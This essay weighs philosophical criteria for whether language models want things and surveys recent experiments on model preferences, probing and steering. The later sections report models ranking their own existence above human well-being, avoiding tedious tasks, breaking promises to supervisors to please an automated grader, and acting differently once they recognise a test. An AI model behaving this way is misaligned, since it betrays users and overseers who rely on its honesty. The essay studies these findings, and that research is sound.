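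Bennett's "unity condition" lets us explain behaviour by wants only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. To apply it, we list the situations and the actions, then look for a simpler rule that covers them all. A simple rule covers the thermostat, and the die does the same thing in every situation. The chess program reaches checkmate through a huge variety of moves, which no short list of stimuli and responses would predict.

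This condition fits well with random sampling. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and sounds, and the effect on the market will be much the same. If a system has twenty ways of getting a poem written and uses each of them 5 per cent of the time, the poem is certain to be written even though each route is improbable. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett says that we can treat a chess computer as having goals whether or not its operations are determinate. Its opponent can predict that it will protect its queen, even without knowing how it will do so.

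Varying the situation also helps show which outcome a system is pursuing. Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives an alarm call wants its companions to climb a tree or to believe that a leopard is near. The first answer fits if the monkey calls only when its companions could climb, while the second fits better if it calls whenever they could use the information in any way.

A hungry newborn is a problem for this condition because it can do little except cry, whatever it wants. The best reply is that a lack of routes counts against a desire only if the system has other abilities and doesn't use them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI, where repeated failure may reflect limited ability and not the absence of a goal. Radio Man has an adult's abilities and doesn't use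 them, so his lack of routes does count against a desire.

### Repair after bad luck

Suppose a model has to write a poem, save it and post it online, which takes five steps. At each step the sampler has a 0.8 chance of drawing a suitable action. If one bad draw ruins the task, the chance of success is:

`0.8^5 ≈ 0.33`

Now suppose the model notices each failure and can retry a step up to twice, with the same chance each time. A step then fails only if three draws in a row go wrong:

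`1 − 0.2^3 = 0.992, and 0.992^5 ≈ 0.96`

The model's individual actions are as random as before, and at least one first attempt still fails in two runs out of three. But the model now posts the poem 96 per cent of the time. If it recognises only half of its failures, its chance of success drops to about 55 per cent.

The definitions of desire left open what to say when a model that supposedly wants to write a poem answers "summary" because of an unlucky draw. Looking for repair helps us decide. If the draw thwarted a desire, we would expect the model to try to get back to the poem. If it writes the summary without any sign of a setback, there is little reason to think it wanted to write something else. An experimenter could test this by inserting "summary" at the start of the model's answer and letting it continue, though a model trained to write coherent text might stick with "summary" because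 of that training alone.

The loaded die does nothing to correct a throw that isn't a six. Somebody could build a machine that throws it up to three times and stops at a six, which would raise the rate of sixes from 30 to 66 per cent, but then the machine would be making the correction, not the die. But if the chess program's random pick leads to a worse position than it predicted, the program itself works out the best continuation from there.

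The thermostat, though, also switches the heater back on when somebody opens a window and the room cools. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, call this kind of return after a disturbance "persistence". They give the example of a homing torpedo that turns back towards its target after the noise of passing whales draws it off course. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) counts such cases as goal-directed because, it argues, goal-directedness does not require intentionality, meaning states that are about something. Even a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, so returning after a disturbance cannot by itself be enough for wanting.

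Barandiaran and Rama offer a stricter condition in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. They require a system to compensate for disturbances or switch strategies, and also to stop for an appropriate reason, such as recognising success or giving up. A thermostat with a broken heater would leave the switch on indefinitely, whereas a person in that room would find a blanket, call an engineer, or eventually give up and go to bed.

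The condition can also exclude too much. A voter who marks the wrong box may not notice until after casting the ballot, but they still wanted the other candidate to win. The condition is a fair test only when the system has a chance to notice the mistake and do something about it, which a model that answers in one word does not have.

### Orderly trade-offs

People's desires compete, and the stronger usually wins. If a system has desires of different strengths, its choices between pairs of options should fit together. Write P(A, B) for the probability that it picks A over B, and suppose that P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2. Two standard requirements are:

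- Weak stochastic transitivity: `P(A, C) ≥ 1/2`
- Strong stochastic transitivity: `P(A, C) ≥ the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C)`

Suppose a model picks a poem over a summary 70 per cent of the time, and the summary over a table 70 per cent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick the poem over the table at least 50 per cent of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70 per cent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains why the strong form follows if choices reflect positions on a single scale of value. When the summary lies between the poem and the table on that scale, the distance from the poem to the table is at least as large as the distance from the summary to either one.

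In Luce's model, choice probabilities follow the softmax formula, so odds multiply. If the language model picks the poem over a third option at odds of 7:3, and that option over the table at 7:3, it should pick the poem over the table at odds of 49:9, or about 84 per cent of the time.

To test this, an experimenter has to ask about each pair separately and repeatedly. If a model's true rate of picking the poem over the table is 60 per cent, the table will still come out ahead in about one in eight sets of 20 trials. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) therefore assumes that the choices are not transitive and requires evidence that they are, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to have found a preference. A model that picked the poem over the summary, the summary over the table and the table over the poem, each 70 per cent of the time, would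 fail the test because no ranking of the tasks fits those choices.

The strong form is too strict for people. Suppose Janet is torn between a mango and a pear and picks each half the time. She would nearly always take a mango with a penny over a mango without one. Strong transitivity then requires her to nearly always take the mango and penny over the pear, but adding a penny would hardly change how often she picks the pear. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) likewise finds that random choices can be as rational as possible, by its measure, without being strongly transitive.

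A system can fail even weak transitivity when each of its choices comes from a clear ranking. Suppose a language model plays one of three characters, each equally likely. From best to worst, the first ranks the options poem, summary, table; the second ranks them summary, table, poem; and the third ranks them table, poem, summary. Across many conversations, the poem beats the summary, the summary beats the table, and the table beats the poem, each two times in three. To allow for this, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) considers both weak transitivity and a second statistical model, in which each choice comes from a ranking drawn at random. A good fit to the second model would suggest several sets of preferences rather than a single set.

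Order can also exist without motivation. Suppose a die has a 0.49 chance of landing six, 0.21 of landing five, 0.09 of landing four, and 0.07 for each other face. Among throws that land six or five, 70 per cent are sixes. Among those that land five or four, 70 per cent are fives, and among those that land six or four, 84 per cent are sixes. These figures match Luce's prediction exactly, because a single number for each face fixes all the odds. The same would be true of any three tokens if we took their probabilities from one list of logits, so the experimenter has to ask about each pair in a separate prompt.

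Consistent choices across separate pairwise comparisons don't guarantee motivation. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes rankings in which the difference between two chatbots' merit scores gives the chance that one beats the other. Those results are strongly transitive, but they reflect how good the chatbots are rather than any desire to win. A model's choices between words might be just as consistent if it favoured the word that was more common in its training text.

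A defender of this condition can require the system to rank outcomes rather than labels, so that it still chooses the same task if the labels change. They can also require it to give up more for an outcome that it ranks higher. The chess program does this when it declines to take a knight because it would lose a rook a few moves later. The thermostat fails because it has nothing to trade, but a simple creature with only one desire would fail for the same reason.

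### An inner state that explains the pattern

An enormous table that listed the right move for every situation could in principle produce good behaviour of all these kinds. Chess programs use such tables for endings with only a few pieces. Someone who thinks that the table does not want to win can also require that a system contain a state that represents an outcome, or how good an outcome is, and that this state cause the system's pattern of choices.

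The test is to find the state and change it. If a programmer sets the value of a queen to zero, the chess program will give up queens in all sorts of positions. Such a state is much harder to find in a language model's network, but Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers need to look inside models as well as at their behaviour. The loaded die fails this test because the weight inside it, which explains why it lands on six so often, does not represent sixes.

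Dennett notes that nothing in a thermostat is specifically about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody attached it to different equipment. This casts doubt on whether the thermostat passes, even though turning its dial changes the temperature it maintains. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms, and more reasonable to say that its states are about heat. An inner state therefore gets much of its meaning from the flexible behaviour it supports.

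This condition excludes too much if it requires a separate inner item with an exact content. Dennett jokes about a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer wants beans without wanting any particular number. Dennett thinks we easily imagine desires as sentences stored in the head because we often have to put them into words. A more reasonable version would allow the state to be vague and spread across a network, as long as changing it changed the system's choices in the expected way.

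Another proposal is that a tendency counts as a wanting only if reward shaped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces Schroeder's learning-based theory of desire to Fred Dretske, who held that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Bennett doubts that origins matter, because people attributed desires to animals long before anyone had a theory of evolution, so those attributions can't have depended on knowing what the animals had evolved to do.

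Bennett seems right about the definition. If two networks had identical weights, one through training and the other by chance, it would be odd if only the first could want things, though philosophers who define a desire by its function would disagree. Knowing what a developer rewarded is still useful, because it suggests which outcomes to look for inside the network.

### What changes with the temperature?

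The inner-state condition is the least affected, because temperature can change the network's calculation only by changing the text that it reads.

Orderly trade-offs also survive a change in temperature if each answer is a single token. Temperature divides the log-odds of every pair by the same number, which preserves weak transitivity, strong transitivity and Luce's pattern. In the example with choice rates of 70, 70 and 84 per cent, doubling the temperature gives 60, 60 and 70 per cent. Very low temperatures can hide a violation. Rates of 90, 90 and 60 per cent violate strong transitivity, but all three approach 100 per cent as the temperature nears zero. Trade-offs are less sure to stay orderly when answers can be worded in several ways, because changing the temperature can then reverse which outcome is more likely.

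After a moderate change in temperature, a model's tendency can still depend on its beliefs and use many routes to the same outcome. At T = 2, swapping the labels on the form should still raise the probability of "table" from 0.186 to 0.506. As the temperature rises further, both probabilities approach one-third, and we can no longer tell from the model's output whether it has understood the swap.

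Repair gives the most striking results. Suppose again that each of five steps succeeds with a probability of 0.8 at T = 1, and that a single token decides between success and failure. The last column is explained below:

| Temperature | One attempt succeeds | All five steps, no repair | All five steps, up to two retries each | Goal-directedness score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 74% | 99.9% | 0.47 |
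| 1 | 80% | 33% | 96% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 67% | 13% | 83% | 0.06 |

When the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2, the model without repair succeeds less than half as often, but the model with repair still finishes the task five times in six. This assumes that it still recognises its failures, which a high temperature could also disrupt. Under greedy decoding, a model whose top token is wrong will repeat the failure unless the record of that failure changes what it does next.

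The score in the last column comes from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming it picks at random. With two options, the score runs from 0 for random choice to 0.69 for always choosing the best one. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. Doubling the value of the cheese leaves the score unchanged, so the score measures how reliably a system pursues a goal, not how much the goal is worth to it.

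If we treated the die's landing as a choice and a prize for sixes as the goal, the loaded die would score about 0.05, almost as high as the model's single attempt at T = 2. But if the winning number changed at random before each throw, the die's score would fall to zero because it cannot adjust. A mouse that followed the cheese from side to side would keep its score. A system can therefore have a goal despite a low score at one temperature, or score above zero in one situation without having a goal.

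### Are the conditions enough, or only evidence?

The three devices do very differently across the five conditions:

| Condition | Thermostat | Loaded die | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on belief | No | No | Within chess |
| Many routes | No | No | Yes |
| Repair | Yes, by one method | No | Yes |
| Orderly trade-offs | Nothing to trade | Order only | Yes |
| Inner state | Only loosely | No | Yes |

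If the conditions are jointly sufficient, the chess program wants to win. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett thinks doubts about whether it "really" has desires are misplaced, because an opponent makes the same predictions whether it has desires or only something like them. But he also calls its rationality "pinched and artificial", which suggests that wanting is a matter of degree. Bennett agrees that talk of wants can be more or less justified, but insists that for some things it isn't justified at all. On this view, the chess program has something like a desire to win, but a very narrow one, because the program can't respond to anything outside the game.

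Other philosophers, including van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a definite threshold for agency because we treat agents differently from machines. We rely on a machine, but we may trust an agent, give it responsibilities and adjust our behaviour to what it is likely to do. This is a good reason to want a threshold, but it doesn't establish where the threshold for desire should be. A company deciding whether to let a model manage its accounts needs to know how the model will behave when circumstances change, and the five tests can help with that whether or not the model's states count as desires.

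The conditions are not all necessary, since babies, voters and people who regret being born can each fail to meet one and still want things. Whether they are sufficient together depends on the theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rank theories of belief and desire by how much inner structure they require, from dispositionalism to representationalism. A dispositionalist who cares only about behaviour might accept the first four conditions as enough, while a representationalist would also require the fifth. For anyone undecided between these theories, the conditions are best treated as evidence, which is much stronger when they are met together. Orderly choices alone could reflect how common certain words are, but that explanation is hard to defend if the order also stays the same when the options are relabelled and the system recovers from bad draws to get what it ranked highest.

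Showing that ordinary mechanisms explain everything the system does would not weaken this evidence. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of goal-directedness. In the weak sense, physics and chemistry could in principle explain the behaviour in full. In the strong sense, only a goal could, and the paper places this sense outside biology. Dennett similarly argues that Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

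### Could all five hold without anything mattering?

The chess program might meet all five conditions without caring whether it wins. If a programmer reversed the sign of its scores, it would play just as skilfully to lose. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same value to a system that always does the worst thing for a goal as to one that always does the best. Nothing in the conditions seems to make winning good for the program or losing bad for it. If wanting something requires that it matter to whoever wants it, the conditions omit the most important requirement.

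Galen Strawson's theory of desire supports this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Strawson holds that a state can be about something only if its owner is conscious, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to desire. On that view, the program's scores are not about winning, and giving it more routes or better methods of repair would not change that.

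A defender of action-based theories can reply that the reversed program shows less than it seems to. If a surgeon could rewire Janet's brain so that she pursued pears and avoided mangoes, this wouldn't show that she had never wanted mangoes. Even in dreamless sleep, when she feels nothing, Janet still wants to finish her degree. Strawson could answer that she is still disposed to feel pleased when she graduates, whereas the program isn't disposed to feel anything. That difference is real, but the two sides disagree about whether it is a difference in wanting or only in feeling.

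Someone might instead say that an outcome matters to a system only if it seems good to the system, but that condition may be too strict. The Encyclopedia points out that rats appear to want to get away from cats, although they probably don't represent anything as good.

The objection is stronger when the question is whether we should care about a system's desires for the system's own sake. If a chess program can want to win without minding whether it loses, it is hard to see how beating it could harm it. But its desire could matter a great deal to people if the program controlled something more important than a chess game and pursued its goal by any available means.

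## Do language models' choices have that structure?

Since 2025, several teams have looked for parts of this structure in language models. Orderly trade-offs are the easiest part to test, because researchers only have to ask a model repeatedly to choose between two things. Researchers have also searched for an inner state behind the choices, offered models their favourite outcomes as rewards for good work, and changed what models believe to see whether they act differently.

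### Ranking imagined outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders, sampled repeatedly and combined the answers.

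This gives a choice rate for each pair, and they set no cut-off above which a rate becomes a preference. Instead, they look for the values that best explain all the rates together. They use Thurstone's model of choice:

`P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))`

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ is how much that value fluctuates, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is worth one unit more than y on average, the model should pick x 76 per cent of the time when both have a σ of 1, and 92 per cent of the time when both have a σ of 0.5.

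Larger models answered more decisively and more consistently. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model answered by tossing a coin, a quarter of the sets would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop real value systems as they grow and do not simply repeat opinions from their training text.

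Coherence alone doesn't rule out parroting, though. Most people would rank saving a thousand lives above saving one, and a model that had learned this would answer consistently without caring about anybody. Parroting is a weaker explanation for some other rankings, such as those that placed a model's own existence above human well-being. But in every case the model only had to write a letter to indicate its choice, and the choice had no further effect.

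### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave the choice a consequence. Each of their 20 models had to name its choice on the first line of its answer and then start on the task it had chosen. They ran every model at temperature 1 in three experiments:

- 900 pairs of questions, drawn from 180 real questions on the website Quora and 20 artificial ones
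- 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of work tasks from 44 occupations
- 900 choices between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 words or 20

For the professional tasks, the software cut off each answer after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Wang and colleagues report the results in Elo points, a scale best known from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically over 600 points, so it would pick the favourite about 97 per cent of the time. Models tended to avoid requests for recommendations, ethical judgements, and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Models ranked the question types similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79.

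Nearly every model's favourite was a group of questions that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". To create these questions, the researchers first told models to write about anything they wanted. Of the 400 resulting essays, 84 per cent were contemplative, on themes such as memory and silence. A language model then wrote questions that would lead to similar essays. Wang and colleagues find it surprising that models prefer these to the questions people really ask, since developers train models to be helpful. But a model with a tendency towards contemplative text might both write it when given a free choice of topic and pick questions that lead to it. Both results would then come from the same tendency, which need not be a desire.

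This explanation works less well for the experiment with short and long tasks, because both options involved the same kind of work. Models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. More capable models showed a larger difference. Wang and colleagues call this "tedium aversion" and point out that AI companies have no obvious reason to train it, since many customers want help with tedious work. Models might instead avoid long lists on which they are likely to make mistakes, since a conversion can be wrong in a way that a metaphor cannot. Giving the models a calculator would help separate the two explanations, because it would make the conversions more reliable without making them less tedious.

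### How much of the disorder is noise?

Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles on the Quora questions. They counted cycles directly from the choices, apparently with one choice per pair. At temperature 1, this method produces cycles even for a model whose preferences are perfectly ordered.

Suppose a model ranks a poem above a summary and a summary above a table, and its choices follow Luce's formula. The chance that single draws form a cycle depends on the temperature:

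| Temperature | Picks poem over summary, and summary over table | Picks poem over table | Chance of an apparent cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 97% | 5% |
| 1 | 70% | 84% | 15% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 22% |

The ranking is the same in every row, so the extra cycles at higher temperatures come only from noise. A more capable model could therefore produce fewer cycles just because the gaps between its logits are wider. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models have stronger preferences, meaning fitted choice rates further from 50 per cent. Wider gaps would produce both results, so the two findings may partly be the same.

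Repeating each question many times would separate noise from real disorder in a model's preferences. But decisiveness can't fully explain the very low cycle rates in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, because a model could also decisively choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Wang and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, which also examined models' revealed preferences, found only moderate coherence.

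### Do the choices survive a change of position or persona?

The order of the options strongly affects many models' choices. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias separately and removed it from their Elo scores. For the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points, or about 40 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias reversed between tests, favouring the second option when it chose questions and the first when it chose professional tasks. Models that reasoned before answering generally had smaller biases.

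When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the link between capability and fewer cycles weakened slightly for the Quora questions. For the professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues still prefer the figures that include every model, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for predicting choices, but if the aim is to find out what a model wants, it matters whether the model has no clear preference between two tasks or has one that its habit of picking the first option overrides.

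Personas make a bigger difference to what models choose. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured preferences over 6,000 tasks, mainly in Google's Gemma-3-27B. They fitted a value for each task to the model's choices between pairs of tasks. They compared the model's default assistant behaviour with six personas, each created with a paragraph of instructions. The "mathematician" favoured proofs, the "slacker" favoured quick tasks, and the "evil" persona favoured harmful ones.

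The values for any two of the seven correlated at 0.51 at most, and those of the evil persona and the default assistant correlated at −0.15. But adding only the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the default values, with a correlation of 0.975 on a sample of 200 tasks. So the preferences are fairly stable while the persona stays the same, but a short paragraph that changes the persona can replace them.

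An actor playing a murderer still has their own desires. If a language model similarly had desires underneath its personas, we might expect some trace of them in every persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences towards which all the personas were pulled, and found no clear sign of one. The default assistant's preferences did not have a special role either. This fits the view that any desires belong to the characters better than the view that they belong to the network.

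### A state that researchers can find and change

Gilg and colleagues also looked for an inner state behind these choices. As a network processes text, it produces thousands of internal numbers for each token. They recorded these numbers at the end of each task description and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict how highly the model valued the task. The probe's predictions for tasks it had not seen correlated with the actual values at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba.

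A probe might predict a model's choices by detecting the topic, without finding any state that represents how good the task is. If a model usually chooses mathematics tasks, for example, a probe that recognised mathematics would predict its choices well. To test this, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. In Gemma, the probe's score for harmful tasks was 4.52 lower than for harmless ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under an evil persona. They also trained a second probe on the output of a program that encodes only the content of a text, and its scores did not reverse. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank under the evil persona but did not reverse.

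They then changed the state by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal numbers while it runs. They used the pattern of weights from the probe. For each of 150 pairs of tasks, they added the pattern while Gemma processed one task and subtracted it while Gemma processed the other. Depending on the direction and strength of the steering, Gemma chose the first of these tasks in between about 1 per cent and about 99 per cent of its answers. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. The probe's pattern also controlled the choices of the six personas, even though the probe was trained only on the default assistant.

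This is close to changing the value of a queen in the chess program. But the same experiment failed on Qwen, where steering shifted the rate by only about 6 percentage points in a small trial with ten pairs. The probe had predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's, so even when a preference can be read from a network's internal numbers, changing those numbers may not change its choices.

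Gemma doesn't seem to need this pattern either. When Gilg and colleagues removed it, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. They suggest that other parts of the network also carry the information. That would not rule out a desire, but it means they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

Another experiment tested whether the state concerns the task or only the letter that the model is about to write. Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's internal numbers at the end of the prompt from a run with the two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice about 84 per cent of the time. The figure was about 75 per cent when they changed the labels from A and B to 1 and 2, but only 31 per cent when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The state therefore seems to carry information about both the task and its position, and a bias towards the letter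 "A" alone would not explain these results.

It is less clear that the state amounts to finding a task good. The probe also gave different scores to true and false statements, and steering with its pattern could make Gemma comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Gilg and colleagues argue that the state isn't just a signal to obey the persona's instructions, because they could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks. They accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out.

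### Will a model work harder for an outcome it ranks highly?

If Janet wants a mango, she will usually put some effort into getting one. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They first repeated the method from *Utility Engineering* on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were government policies or saving different numbers of people or animals. The fitted values correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back for checking. Saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher value.

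Each model then entered a writing competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The two versions of the prompt used outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of that model's ranking, respectively. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Three other models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. The models made their choices at temperature 0 and wrote at temperature 1.

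Over 8,400 pairs, the promise of a preferred outcome made almost no difference. The other comparisons show that the same models could write better or worse on these tasks:

| Comparison | How often the first text won, ignoring ties | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort, against not told | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
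| Called "world-class", against called "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the preferred outcome, but 25 showed a clear benefit from the call for effort. A wider gap in value between the two outcomes didn't reliably help either. The slope of the win rate against that gap was 0.0040, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual method of asking for choices does not find desires that motivate behaviour as they do in animals.

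One objection is that the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman reply that a call for effort improved the texts, so there was room for improvement, and that a high-ranked outcome did no better than the same starting prompt. Their reply seems right for these four tasks, but the tasks were not chosen at random. Ackerman has explained that the two researchers turned to them after a call for effort did not improve scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.

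The models might also not have believed that any sponsor would save a thousand lives because of an essay. A person who thought the promise was fake wouldn't try harder either. Ackerman has replied that harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did affect the writing. But reading about something harmful might make a model write worse even if it didn't believe the harm would happen. A better reply is that when the models wrote out their reasoning, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value. Promising outcomes the models preferred also didn't improve their essays when they were allowed to reason about the task.

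The result for harmful outcomes is the most interesting for the question about desire, because the models may have wanted to prevent harm and written worse texts to lose the competition. Harmful words could also disrupt a model's writing, or training to refuse such requests could partly carry over. It would help to reverse the rule, so that the sponsor promises to fund the harmful project only if the text loses. A model that wanted to prevent the harm should then write better than usual, while a model that merely reacted to the words should still write worse.

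### Reported motivation and choice

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* seems to conflict with earlier experiments. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) had five models rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between the two tasks in each of 1,500 pairs, making each choice twice at the default temperature. Each choice appeared to commit the model to doing the task it picked, but the software stopped it once it had chosen.

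When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly. Nahum and colleagues treat two matching choices as a clear preference. This is a low standard, because random choices would match half the time. A model that picked one task at a steady rate of 70 per cent would also switch in 42 per cent of pairs of choices. But chance matches would tend to shrink the 12-point difference, so the link between ratings and choices is probably real.

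Ratings also predicted the quality of the work, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. But the tasks included counting to a billion, physical actions that a model cannot perform, and requests that it ought to refuse. A model could rate such tasks low because it expects to fail at them, and then fail. Ackerman makes a similar point when comparing the two papers, saying that a model's report of how much it would like to do a task may partly be a prediction of how well it will do it. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by varying only the reward.

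The two papers agree more closely in their experiments on rewards. When Nahum and colleagues promised $1,000 for one of the two tasks, models picked that task 81 per cent of the time. When they instead described one task as too difficult to be worth the effort, models picked it only 12.5 per cent of the time. Discouraging remarks also made the models' work worse, but promises and encouragement did not reliably improve it. Both papers' results are consistent with models that choose in line with what a prompt presents as valuable but do not work harder to get it.

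According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. If a desire must affect many kinds of behaviour, this is evidence against calling those preferences desires. It is weaker evidence against the preferences that Wang and colleagues found, because those concern which tasks to do, and nobody offered the models their favourite tasks as a reward for something else.

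### Changing what a model believes

None of these results shows whether a model changes its behaviour when it learns of another way to get what it wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often rates the model's answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, models of both kinds behave identically, and their output probabilities could be identical too.

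To test whether a model follows its developers or its grader, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding problem that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. When a model believes that the leaders prefer honesty and the grader rewards finishing, it should keep the promise if it follows its developers and break it if it follows the grader.

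The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The percentages come from about 300 trials in each condition:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

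The late version's behaviour followed what it believed the grader would reward. With the opposite belief, it almost always kept its promise, so the 87 per cent does not reflect a fixed tendency to break promises. Stalnaker's definition requires this dependence on belief, which a single output probability cannot show.

Both sets of documents discussed finishing tasks and honesty, and differed in who preferred which, so the documents probably didn't work just by making the model read a lot about finishing tasks. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding habits, such as which kind of loop to use. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In the early version, both sets of documents also had the side effect of making broken promises less common, probably because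 both drew attention to honesty.

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because stating the grader's preference in the prompt is less reliable. Models sometimes recognised such a statement as a test and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted to see. But training changes the network's weights, so the two copies are different networks, and some of the difference between them could come from changes other than the new belief.

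Højmark and colleagues' experiment shows that someone who knew only how often the model broke promises would badly mispredict its behaviour after its beliefs changed. But even this experiment leaves open what the late version ultimately wants, if it wants anything. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval to avoid being changed by further training. The researchers count both as "reward-seeking" because both lead to the same behaviour in their tests.

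### What counts as a preference, and at what temperature?

The six teams turn repeated choices into preferences in different ways:

| Source | Models | What counts as a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | A difference in fitted value, based on rates pooled over both orders |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | A difference in fitted value, after removing the effect of position |
| Gilg and colleagues | 2 in the main tests | A difference in fitted value, with the order of options randomised |
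| Nahum and colleagues | 5 | The same choice twice |
| Zhou and Ackerman | 7 | A place in the top or bottom third of the fitted values |
| Højmark and colleagues | Versions of o3 and gpt-oss-120b | A difference in behaviour between two opposite beliefs |

None of these teams sets a rate, such as 60 or 90 per cent, at which a model counts as preferring something. However, a fitted value can make a slight leaning look like a firm ranking. If a model picks a poem over a summary 52 per cent of the time, the poem gets the higher value, just as it would at 98 per cent.

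Helzner ran the same model at several temperatures, but none of the results described here come from doing that. Wang and colleagues used temperature 1 throughout, Nahum and colleagues used the default, and Zhou and Ackerman used temperature 0 for choices, which they say matches the method of *Utility Engineering*. Temperature can matter a great deal when a model also favours one position.

Suppose a model leans towards the poem by 200 Elo points and towards the first option by 400, and answers with a single token. At temperature 1, it picks the poem 97 per cent of the time when the poem comes first and 24 per cent when it comes second, for an average of 60 per cent. At temperature 0, it always picks whichever option comes first, so the average is exactly 50 per cent. The lower temperature makes single answers more consistent but hides the model's preference for the poem.

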